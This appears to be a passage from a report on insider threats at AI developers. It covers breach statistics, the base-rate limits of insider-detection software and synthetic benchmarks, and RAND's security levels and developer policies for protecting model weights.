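The share of breaches caused by insiders also varies widely by industry. In Verizon's data, insiders were behind 22% of breaches in education and 19% in healthcare, but 3% at utilities and 1% in transport. Hospitals and schools handle large numbers of personal records and send many of them to other people, which creates opportunities for mistakes. At utilities, espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches, and a single campaign by state hackers can add many victims to a sector's total. The low insider share at utilities may therefore reflect an unusually high number of attacks by outsiders rather than more trustworthy staff.

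The category closest to AI developers is the information industry, which includes software publishers and data-hosting companies. Insiders were behind 11% of its breaches. However, the category also includes newspapers, film studios and telephone companies, most of which have nothing like model weights to protect.

### Four answers from the same year

The share of breaches attributed to insiders can depend heavily on whether mistakes are counted. Suppose that insiders are involved in 200 of 1,000 breaches, and that 150 of those 200 are mistakes. The insider share is 20% if mistakes count, but 5% if only malicious breaches do.

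Suppose also that outsiders used stolen credentials in 300 of the other 800 breaches. A researcher who counts credential thieves as insiders will attribute 500 of the 1,000 breaches to insiders.

A survey company then asks the firms whether they had an "insider incident", a term that also covers small mistakes that never led to a breach, such as an unapproved upload that somebody deleted in time. Assume there were 5,000 incidents, an average of one per firm, and that they occurred at random. The share of firms with at least one is then:

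1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Some firms had two or three incidents and about 37% had none.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of breaches did malicious insiders cause? | 5% |
| What share involved an insider, including mistakes? | 20% |
| What share involved an insider or a stolen credential? | 50% |
| What share of firms had an insider incident? | 63% |

All four answers are correct, but only the first shows how often trusted people cause breaches on purpose. At most 50 of the 5,000 firms (1%) had such a breach that year.

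A longer survey period also raises the last figure. Over two years at the same rate, 86% of firms would report at least one incident. BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises* reports a real survey covering two years, a Ponemon study sponsored by the security company OPSWAT. It found that 61% of organisations had suffered file-related breaches caused by negligent or malicious insiders. That result is compatible with malicious insiders causing a few per cent of breaches.

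The Ponemon study for DTEX included only organisations that had already had an insider incident, so it can show what incidents cost those organisations but not what share of all organisations have them.

### What the counts leave out

Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. Sabotage can therefore be a serious security incident without being a breach, as when an employee deletes files, spoils a training run or crashes a server. Davis Lu's kill switch and the alleged tampering at ByteDance would not count as breaches unless data also leaked. The same is true of access that someone has planted but not yet used.

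Verizon recorded 1,141 incidents of deliberate misuse, of which 375 had no confirmed disclosure of data. Including those 375 barely changes misuse's share of the total, because Verizon also recorded more incidents than breaches overall. But a company mainly worried about sabotage should start from the incident figures rather than the breach figures.

Australia's scheme has a different gap because it covers only personal information. A business that lost chip designs, model weights or an unpublished training method would not have to notify the OAIC unless personal information was also involved. The 5% figure for rogue insiders is therefore a good guide to how often insiders look up or leak customers' records, but a poor guide to how often they commit industrial espionage.

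Organisations may also deal with a case privately, since publicity could embarrass them and alarm their customers. A manager who finds that an employee has copied files can recover the laptop, obtain a signed promise and let the person resign. Verizon notes that companies do not have to disclose publicly that they accidentally hired a North Korean IT worker.

Other thefts remain unknown even to the victim. An engineer who takes documents to his next job wants nobody to notice, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to collect a ransom. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so the recorded share of malicious insiders is almost certainly too low.

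It is harder to say how far the recorded number of insider breaches falls below the true number. Verizon's data contain about 26 breaches by outsiders for every one involving deliberate misuse. For the true numbers to be equal, a breach by an outsider would have to be 26 times as likely to be recorded as one involving deliberate misuse. This seems implausible for breaches as a whole, since many outsiders also try to remain hidden. It is more plausible for the theft of know-how, which people can memorise and take with them.

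### Frequency and severity

A rare kind of breach may deserve more attention than a common one if each case does enough damage. The evidence on how much damage insiders do is mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different units.

Breaches by rogue insiders tend to affect far fewer people than cyber incidents do. In the OAIC's figures for the second half of 2024, the median breach by a rogue insider affected 18 people and the median cyber incident affected 182. The averages were further apart, at 416 and 15,357, because a few cyber incidents were very large. Breaches caused by human error affected a median of one person and an average of 79.

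Malicious insiders look worse when breaches are measured by cost. In the 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, their attacks cost an average of $4.92 million, the most of any type of attack for the second year running. Attacks through suppliers averaged $4.91 million and phishing $4.8 million. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average for all breaches at $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before, so the 2025 average was about $4.45 million. Breaches by malicious insiders therefore cost roughly 10% more than the average breach in 2025.

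Their first place in the ranking means very little, though, because a gap of $10,000 between insiders and suppliers could easily be chance. If about 40 of some 600 breaches involved malicious insiders, and the cost of individual breaches had a standard deviation of $3 million, the uncertainty in the average for insiders (its standard error) would be $3 million divided by the square root of 40, or about $470,000.

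A 10% higher cost per breach also does little to offset a low frequency. If malicious insiders cause 5% of breaches and each of those breaches costs 10% more than average, they account for about 5.5% of the total cost.

Mistakes count for more in Ponemon's figures. Help Net Security reports an average annual cost of $19.5 million per organisation, of which negligence accounts for $10.3 million, malicious insiders for $4.7 million and credential theft for $4.5 million. The average negligent incident cost about $747,000. That is far more than an email sent to one wrong person could plausibly cost, so Ponemon's "material" incidents must be much more serious than the typical Australian error. DTEX has a commercial interest in a high total, although that does not make the figures wrong.

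None of these measures suits AI developers particularly well. Stealing a training method exposes no customer's personal data, and the cost may be sales lost to a competitor several years later. Verizon says the damage from a malicious employee can occasionally rival or exceed that of an external attack, particularly when the employee has privileged access. For a company with a few very valuable secrets, the worst plausible case matters more than the average, and a sample of ordinary breaches provides little information about the worst case.

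### Volunteers, recruits and plants

Breach counts rarely record whether an insider acted alone or for somebody else. In a 2013 study of about 120 British insider cases, CPNI, the predecessor of Britain's National Protective Security Authority, found that around three-quarters of the insiders had acted on their own initiative. Fewer than one in ten had taken the job to exploit it, and outsiders had recruited or exploited most of the rest.

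The study is more than a decade old and covers only insiders who were caught. People who act on impulse probably make more mistakes than those trained by an intelligence service, so planted insiders may have been more common than the cases suggest. Still, the main result fits the later pattern at AI companies, where Linwei Ding seems to have approached his Chinese backers himself.

North Korea's remote workers have probably changed the proportions since then. Verizon estimates that these workers have used about 15,000 possible stolen identities, typically three to five each at any one time. This implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon says only that the number could be in the low thousands, with considerable uncertainty. A few thousand planted workers would far outnumber the planted insiders that CPNI found, although Verizon's estimate is worldwide and CPNI studied a sample of British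 cases.

Most of the activity Verizon examined was aimed at earning wages. Verizon found some indications that the workers help other state hackers gain access, but too little data to confirm this. A rise in planted insiders therefore does not imply an equal rise in planted spies.

There is less new evidence about recruitment. Verizon cites research by NetClean, a company that detects illegal and extreme material on work computers. Across almost 270,000 machines, about one employee in 500 had opened material serious enough to expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content. Someone could try to coerce these employees, but nobody has shown that a foreign service approached any of them.

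### The evidence for AI infrastructure

There is no comparable count for AI developers. There are only a handful of public cases (Ding, Alfozan, Tian, Wang and the changes to Grok's prompt), and some are still allegations. These cases show that insiders can take or damage valuable things at AI companies, but not how often this happens.

No public dataset gives the number of people with access to weights and training code, or the total number of breaches at AI developers, so researchers can't use public data to calculate the rate of insider cases per person with access or as a share of all breaches. The true number of insider cases is also unknown.

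Statistics on "AI breaches" do not show how often insiders cause breaches at developers of large models. IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of organisations had experienced a breach targeting AI models or applications, but this figure does not separate insiders from outsiders. The sample also covers 17 industries, so many of these organisations must use AI rather than develop large models, and an attack on a company's customer-service chatbot could count.

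There is better evidence that employees carelessly expose the kinds of information AI companies want to protect. Verizon examined about 858,000 alerts from data-loss-prevention software about staff sending data to unapproved generative AI tools. Source code was by far the most common type of data, and research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the alerts, or about 27,000. Two-thirds of the people who used AI services on work devices did so through personal accounts. The alerts indicate violations of company policy rather than confirmed breaches, and one person can cause many of them.

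Theft would be easiest to define for model weights. The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by experts from many countries, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The prosecutions of Ding and Alfozan have not changed this, because neither man is accused of taking weights.

In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Whether this counts as theft depends on the definition, because the customer had received the model legitimately and no one had to break in. The model was not among the most valuable, but the case shows that weights have already leaked through authorised access.

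The absence of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose ten developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years. If each developer had a 9.5% chance of a theft each year, independent of the others and of earlier years, the chance of no thefts in those 30 developer-years would be (1 − 0.095)³⁰, or about 5%. A yearly risk of almost one in ten would therefore still be just compatible with seeing no thefts, even if every theft became known.

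If developers discovered and disclosed only half of all thefts, the upper limit would rise to about 19%. These limits are the highest risks that the record cannot rule out, and the actual risk could be far lower. To narrow the range, developers would need logs good enough to detect thefts, and would have to disclose the ones they find.

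## Why malicious insiders are hard to detect

Malicious insiders are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff and that one of them is secretly copying its research for a competitor. The company's monitoring software flags 90% of such people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it will produce 0.9 correct alerts and about 50 false positives (1% of 4,999 people), so the chance that a flagged person is guilty is:

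0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

People tend to guess a much higher number because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget the base rate, which here is one in 5,000. This is called the base-rate fallacy. Detecting more malicious insiders would hardly help, since even a detection rate of 100% would raise the chance that a flagged employee is guilty only to 2%. To raise that chance to 50%, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.018%, or one honest employee in roughly 5,550.

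The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US Department of Energy, gives a similar example in which ten of 10,000 government employees are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies also wrongly flags 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces that number to 39, but then eight of the ten spies pass. The council called this choice unacceptable, even though it had assumed a more accurate test than the research justified.

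False alarms matter even more if software classifies single events instead of people. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would still be paying attention to them.

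### Testing every week

If the company ran its test every week and each week's errors were independent, it would get about 2,600 false positives a year. Each honest employee would have about a 41% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵²), so about 2,000 innocent people would come under suspicion. If the guilty employee did something detectable in only one of those weeks, about one alert in 2,900 would be correct.

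Repeated checks are more useful against an insider who is active for longer. Suppose the company investigates only people whom the software flags two weeks in a row. It will catch 81% of insiders who are active in both weeks and investigate, on average, only 0.5 honest employees flagged by chance. A person flagged twice then has about a 62% chance of being guilty.

But in practice, false alarms tend to recur. An administrator who works at night and copies whole disks for backups will look unusual every week. If half of the honest people flagged one week are flagged again the next, 25 of them will be flagged in both weeks, and the chance that someone flagged twice is guilty drops to about 3%. The company therefore needs a second source of evidence that isn't prone to the same false alarms as the first.

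Decoy files, often called honeypots, are one possible source of evidence, because honest staff have little reason to open them. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how this evidence accumulates. Requiring more of it before accusing anyone reduces false accusations if nothing else changes. However, to catch the same share of malicious insiders, a company then has to adjust the number of decoys and the length of monitoring. This can cancel the reduction in false accusations, presumably because honest staff have more opportunities to open a decoy by mistake. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed insider does compared with a false accusation.

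Waiting for more evidence before confirming an alert reduces false alarms but delays detection. In a simulation described in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), stricter confirmation rules cut false positives from 33.7 to 0.2 per run. Under those rules, the system took an average of 53 time steps to confirm a real insider, or 83 if it also had to analyse emails. A thief who needed only one afternoon could leave before the system confirmed the threat. The designers have not yet tested the system on a real company's logs.

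### The CERT datasets

Companies rarely share their staff's activity logs, so most researchers test detectors on synthetic logs. The best known are the CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the company ExactData created for a US military research programme. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer describe simulating 500 days of computer use at a large organisation. The simulated employees have friends, interests, personalities and job satisfaction, which can fall when colleagues lose their jobs.

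The designers then added a few insiders who follow scripts written with advice from counterintelligence experts. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, list five scripts:

- An employee starts logging in after hours, uses removable drives and uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving.
- An employee looks for work with competitors and takes data on a thumb drive.
- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password with software that records keystrokes, then sends an alarming mass email.
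- An employee logs in to another person's machine and emails files home over three months.
- An employee affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox.

The proportion of insiders varies greatly between versions of the dataset. *Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the size of version 5.2, and Jurišić and Tomičić give the sizes of versions 4.2 and 6.2. The table applies the detector from the opening example (90% detection, 1% false positives) to each version. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines the share of insiders caught with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

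| Population | Staff | Malicious insiders | Chance that a flagged person is malicious | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 87% | 0.89 |
| CERT 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 82% | 0.86 |
| CERT 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 10% | 0.18 |
| The company in the example | 5,000 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

So the same detector looks excellent on version 4.2 and nearly useless at the company. Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies and found that almost half used version 4.2 and fewer than a quarter used 6.2. They say this has created a "performance bubble". Studies also rarely report how many alerts an analyst must read to find one insider, the figure an employer would most want to know.

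Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even more misleading. Only 7,316 of the 32.8 million activities in version 4.2 are abnormal, so software that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate.

Version 6.2 is more realistic but has only five insiders. Catching one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so version 6.2 can't reliably distinguish a good method from a slightly better one.

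None of the versions can establish how real insiders behave. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the simulation's settings ad hoc. The logs were also much cleaner than the real data that the research programme later used. They explain that the datasets can test whether software finds the 0.1% of staff who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find the behaviour the designers scripted, which may differ from a real thief's.

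### Language models and more realistic tests

Recent studies have used language models to detect insider threats. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained an openly available model, Qwen3-8B, on written records of innocent employees' days in the CERT data. The model then predicted the text of other days, and the days it predicted less accurately were rated more suspicious.

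On version 4.2, a day from an insider's period of misuse scored higher than a normal day 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The figure rose to 84% when Angdembay scored only the text about behaviour and left out fields such as personality and department. This is a large improvement, but the lie detector in the National Research Council's example would score 90% on the same measure, and it still wrongly flagged 1,598 loyal employees.

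The score also depended partly on who the employee was, so two employees who did exactly the same things could receive different scores. When Angdembay attached another person's profile to a day's activity, the model predicted the same behaviour less accurately.

Some developers of detectors try to justify alerts by identifying patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. Angdembay removed five such patterns and found that the model relied on them to predict behaviour, but no more on days of misuse than on normal days. In a separate analysis of version 6.2, the selected patterns were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse, and all 14 came from the same two people. A manager given such an explanation might think it described theft when it mainly described two unusual employees.

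Other tests of language models have made insiders far easier to find than they would be at a company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) compared ten models on 2,904 synthetic records, of which about one in 28 was relevant to a threat. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used logs in which one entry in 100 came from an insider. By comparison, about one activity in 4,500 is abnormal in CERT 4.2, which is itself an easy version. The ten models in *OrgForge-IT* performed similarly when picking out suspicious material but differed much more in their final verdicts.

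Two projects have used real people for part of their data. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, inserted fictional misconduct into recordings of real computer users. The *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) combined simulated normal activity with attacks that volunteers with technical backgrounds carried out during a 30-day exercise. Volunteers are a better guide than scripts to how people use computers, but these volunteers had permission to attack and no job to lose, so they had less reason to be cautious than real insiders.

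*ADR* (2026) gives figures from a working company, although its system monitors AI agents instead of staff. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts they reviewed to be genuine problems. Another 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them, and 49% were false. These results are much better than 1.8%, but the most common genuine problem was an exposed password or similar credential. Such lapses are much more common than spies at a large company, so the same software would do much worse if it looked only for spies.

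### Why AI developers are a hard setting

The false alerts in ADR came mostly from complex but innocent sessions, such as an agent analysing a large body of code, which is an ordinary task at an AI developer.

Axelsson distinguishes two ways to detect misuse. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a person, while policy detection flags actions that the organisation has forbidden in advance. Anomaly detection needs a stable record of what is usual, which AI developers are particularly unlikely to have.

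The amount of data someone transfers is a poor signal of theft. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a researcher may have to move several saved versions between clusters in a week. A document describing a valuable training method might be one megabyte. An alert for large transfers would therefore keep flagging the researcher's normal work and miss the theft of the method. Changes to training code are no more informative, because researchers make them every day.

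Staff also change projects, and with them the files they open and the machines they use. If software needed eight weeks to learn a person's habits and researchers moved to new work every six months, its record of their habits would be out of date about 30% of the time. Even someone whose habits stay the same can start to look different, because frequent updates to a company's systems change what the logs contain (*Chimera*, 2025). The software could instead compare people with colleagues who do the same job, but there may be only three or four of them, which may be too few to show what is normal.

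AI agents make malicious insiders even harder to detect. An agent working under an employee's account may read hundreds of files overnight. After-hours activity and bulk reading, which might once have suggested theft, are then very weak evidence of it.

Some actions have no ordinary explanation, even at an AI developer. Hardly anyone needs to send model weights to a personal storage account, so a rule against it can work without a record of how the person usually behaves. Axelsson doubted that even policy detection could achieve a low enough false-alarm rate, so there is reason to keep such rules narrow. But narrow rules are easier to evade and cover only the methods of theft that someone has anticipated.

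### Warning signs that colleagues ignored

Colleagues can notice things that software cannot, and a tip about Linwei Ding's presentation in Beijing led Google to his earlier uploads. But organisations often fail to act on what their staff see. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) studied such failures at nuclear and other high-security sites. Nuclear facilities are heavily guarded, yet Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

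CISAC's *Insider threats often ignored* reports that the most striking finding was the "sheer scale of the red flags" that organisations ignored. Some insiders had openly expressed support for Osama bin Laden, or behaved in ways that made colleagues fear for their lives.

Bunn and Sagan attribute part of the problem to a belief they call "not in my organization". Their example in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *How governments and companies can prevent next insider attack* is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. Two of her Sikh bodyguards, one of them a trusted favourite, killed her in 1984. Her security chief had advised her to remove Sikhs from her guard because of Sikh anger over an army attack on the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest site. Following his advice would have prevented the murder, but it would also have punished the other Sikh guards for their religion. Checking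 guards individually might have been fairer, though nobody can know whether it would have worked.

People can find it absurd to suspect someone they have known for a long time. Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, was the leading suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. NTI's *Risky Business* describes him as a respected researcher who wrote witty poems for colleagues when they retired, and says the FBI investigated for years before suspecting him. He killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the case against him.

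Long service is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because malicious insiders usually turn against their employer after joining. They also typically acquire more access than their role gives them, as Martin and Mercer note in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). The background check on an employee of 15 years may therefore be 15 years old, and he may now have far more access than he did when he passed it.

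Staff may also keep quiet because they do not want to ruin a colleague over a suspicion, fear retaliation if the colleague is senior, or assume somebody else has already reported the problem. Reporting is probably easier if the usual response is to offer the colleague help with debt, stress or a dispute at work.

However, the signs are much clearer after the event. Bunn and Sagan studied cases that ended badly, which leaves out people who behaved in the same way and did no harm. Suppose that 80% of malicious insiders have an obvious grievance, and that 5% of honest staff do too. In a company of 5,000 with one malicious insider, about 250 innocent people would have an obvious grievance, and anyone with one would have about a 0.3% chance of being the malicious insider. An explicit threat is a far more useful sign because so few honest people make one. Training staff to report threats and attempts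 to get around security should therefore work better than asking them to report anyone who seems unhappy.

### What monitoring costs honest staff

A false positive can do lasting damage even if the company eventually clears the person. The National Research Council warned that managers who rely on a screening test might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, and that organisations could also lose skilled people who feared a wrong result. Such losses would do serious harm to an AI developer, because experienced researchers can easily join a competitor.

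If a score depends partly on a person's profile, as in Angdembay's experiment, people who differ from most of their colleagues may also come under suspicion more often. At an AI company, these could include foreign researchers who call home at odd hours or travel abroad to see their families. Angdembay cautions that using a profile is not automatically discriminatory, since a job title can help explain unusual activity. An employer would have to compare false-positive rates between groups to find out whether the burden is uneven.

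INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) accepts that intrusive monitoring can erode trust and morale, although INSA, an American intelligence and security association, broadly favours such tools. This also affects security, because people who distrust their employer are less likely to report what they see. Martin and Mercer argue that high levels of trust benefit an organisation well beyond reducing insider risk.

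Monitoring may also discourage whistleblowers. Someone who wants to expose dangerous practices may read documents outside her own project, keep copies and contact a regulator. In monitoring data, this looks much like espionage. INSA suggests using AI to detect changes of tone in employees' messages, partly to identify angry staff who might leak data in protest. Such a tool could easily have flagged the OpenAI employees who, according to Reuters, complained to management about poor security. It is very hard to measure how many people stay silent because of monitoring, since there is no record of the warnings they would have given.

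### The case for behavioural monitoring

Supporters can reply that a detector does not have to prove guilt to be useful. In the opening example it narrows the search from 5,000 people to about 51, each almost ninety times as likely to be guilty as someone picked at random from the 5,000. If an analyst spent two hours on each of the 2,600 alerts in a year of weekly tests, the work would take about three full-time staff. A company that could lose research worth hundreds of millions of dollars might consider their salaries a small expense.

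INSA argues that AI can detect subtle changes in behaviour that fixed rules miss, and can respond faster than people reading logs by hand. It gives examples from banking and government but no error rates, so its paper does not show how well these systems work. Monitoring may also deter people who believe it works. The National Research Council thought even the lie detector could have this effect, but warned that overconfidence in a test can lead an organisation to relax its other precautions.

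Critics can answer that narrowing the search helps only if the next step reliably separates the guilty from the innocent. Doctors can follow a poor screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the lie detector. It recommended using a failed test, if at all, only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. INSA likewise wants human analysts to make the decisions.

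The critics' point is much stronger against monitoring moods than against monitoring actions. The council observed that a question about a specific event, such as whether someone took a file home yesterday, usually has a clear answer, while a general question about loyalty often does not. If software detects that an engineer uploaded 100 files to a personal account, an investigator can open the files, check whether she had permission and search for earlier uploads. The investigator can check little besides her private life if the only finding is that her messages have become less cheerful.

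## Limits on insider access: RAND's security levels, company practice and law

Detectors miss some insiders and mostly flag innocent people, so employers also need to limit the damage that someone nobody suspects can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public plan for AI companies, sets out five levels of protection against the theft of a model's weights. The researchers drew on published material and interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

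RAND's security levels are useful because they tie each measure to the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. RAND says they are a guide rather than a standard, and it does not certify companies.

### What each security level means for insiders

RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights. Most are technical, such as exploiting faulty software. Five depend on people: bribing or persuading an employee, extorting one, placing a candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the company (for example as an investor), and getting its leaders to approve access. Insiders can also help with many of the technical methods, for instance by plugging in a device.

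RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their skill and resources. A company reaches a security level (SL) if it can probably withstand attackers in the class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs, basic security training |
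| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Caps on access, a second approver, background checks, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, delays before code changes, stricter vetting |
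| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, and no one ever alone with the system |

RAND's SL2 is not meant to counter insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND puts insiders in its third class of threats because a robust defence against them costs about as much as one against criminal syndicates.

That grouping is rough. An angry employee acting alone and an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service may have the same access, but the engineer can call on technical help and money. SL3 suits the angry employee better than the engineer. A company worried about the engineer would presumably need SL4 or SL5, and RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

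### Fewer people with access to the weights

At SL2, the whole relevant development team can have access to sensitive systems. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on the output, no more than 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and no more than 20 copy the weights.

Suppose that each person with access has a one in 2,000 chance of turning against the company in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one turns is about 39%. With 100 it is about 5%, and with 20 about 1%.

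This protection would be weaker if a recruiter learned the names of the 20 people who could make copies, because each of them would then be more likely to face a bribe or a threat. RAND therefore recommends keeping details of the security system secret at SL4 and, at SL5, protecting the people who handle sensitive material.

Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

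RAND proposes a compromise that lets people use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher could send data through a model and receive the results, then send training corrections back through it. The interface has to be very restrictive. If it included a function that returned even a single weight, an employee could run that function billions of times and reassemble the model. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying their internals, give full access to the weights, so researchers would have to change how they work.

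Hardware can enforce some of these limits. With confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code that the company has approved. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among priorities in AI security. The technique would stop an administrator from copying the weights out of memory, but not an insider who got a malicious program approved. In 2024 RAND noted that the versions available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks.

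Least privilege applies the same principle to everything else a company owns. Permissions tend to accumulate as people change projects, so at SL3 RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to sensitive systems and that permissions expire unless renewed. Least privilege is limited because people need some access to do their jobs. Linwei Ding, for example, copied the designs of chips he worked on.

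### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large files, so a company can slow theft by restricting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. One of RAND's options for SL3 limits each approved researcher to 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts.

Some leading models were already a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or larger in 2024. At 12 gigabytes a year, one researcher would need about 83 years to take a terabyte. But a less precise copy of the weights, or only part of the model, might still be useful to a thief, so RAND advises companies to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, one researcher would need just over eight years, ten together would need ten months, and all 50 would need two months. The limit protects well against a lone thief but poorly against a large conspiracy, which is much less likely.

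At SL4, the limit covers every connection and is built into the hardware, for example with cables that carry little data, so an insider who controls the software cannot switch it off. Some of the experts called such limits an incredibly useful tool, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

These limits give research methods almost no protection. A month's allowance would cover a thousand one-megabyte documents, and a researcher could also memorise the main idea.

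### The two-person rule and collusion

At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy of the weights. It also says staff must be unable to bypass the rule, for example with a command that forces a change through. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but the company said somebody circumvented it.

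Two insiders who collude can defeat the rule, but a single spy might also manage it with a colleague's help. A colleague scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China, and someone might approve a change as a similar favour without knowing its purpose.

Careless reviewers are probably a larger problem than reviewers who conspire with an insider. Suppose hurried reviewers approve 5% of harmful changes, and an insider can pass off each refused change as an honest mistake. He then has a 64% chance of getting at least one change through in 20 attempts. Assigning reviewers at random would stop him from choosing an accomplice or the most careless colleague, but it would not make reviewers more careful.

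At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code controlling access to the weights take effect. This gives other staff time to object. It also helps against an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers and would otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

Executives are harder to restrict because they can often authorise exceptions. RAND suggests that staff should know how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

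### Logs that administrators cannot edit

Administrators often control the systems that record what they do, so they could delete evidence of their own wrongdoing. At SL2, RAND recommends a log that the system can add to but nobody can edit. At SL4, hardware enforces this by sending records through a device that lets data flow in only one direction, to a separate network that administrators cannot reach.

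This protects entries after the system has written them. An administrator who can switch off recording beforehand may leave a gap, so the company also needs an alert for missing entries.

Logs only help if someone reads them. Google had a record of Ding's first uploads for 19 months before its investigators looked. At SL4, RAND recommends recognising every kind of communication with the systems that hold the weights and raising an alert about anything unfamiliar. This is more realistic for a few isolated machines than for a whole research company, where unfamiliar activity is normal.

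### Vetting, training and departures

RAND recommends background checks for all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Identity checks at hiring can catch impostors, while repeated screening has some chance of finding debts, undisclosed jobs or threats that arise later.

Screening works less well if the employee does not know whom he is helping, because his honest answer to a question about foreign governments would not reveal the connection. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to represent anyone. The recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness if an engineer thinks his company is too secretive, or offer him a way to slow AI down if he thinks it is advancing too fast.

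RAND recommends training staff to recognise and report approaches, then testing them with approaches staged by the security team. It cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases involving convicted employees who took information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

RAND suggests occasional integrity tests at SL4. It says that at least some of these tests deter misconduct, though it accepts that their ability to predict it is unclear.

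Companies should also remove access as soon as someone leaves or no longer needs it. According to DTEX, this stopped the dismissed workers who tried to get back into a blockchain company's database. The engineer in Beijing was able to delete 89 terabytes of data because his old account still worked. But removing an account does not recover documents already copied, and Davis Lu had written code that activated when his account was disabled.

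### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which, for example, Anthropic would adopt stricter measures against misuse and the theft of weights if a model could help someone create biological weapons.

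Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders it did not promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. According to the company's list of changes, the new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the scope of the security standard for ASL-3, its third safety level. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

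Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, which makes the word misleading. The term covered anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore applied to most staff but excluded the people best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion can be defended on the grounds that protection against trusted engineers is expensive, and that excluding a threat openly is more honest than promising security against everyone. But a reader who saw only that the standard covered employees could easily have overestimated the protection it offered.

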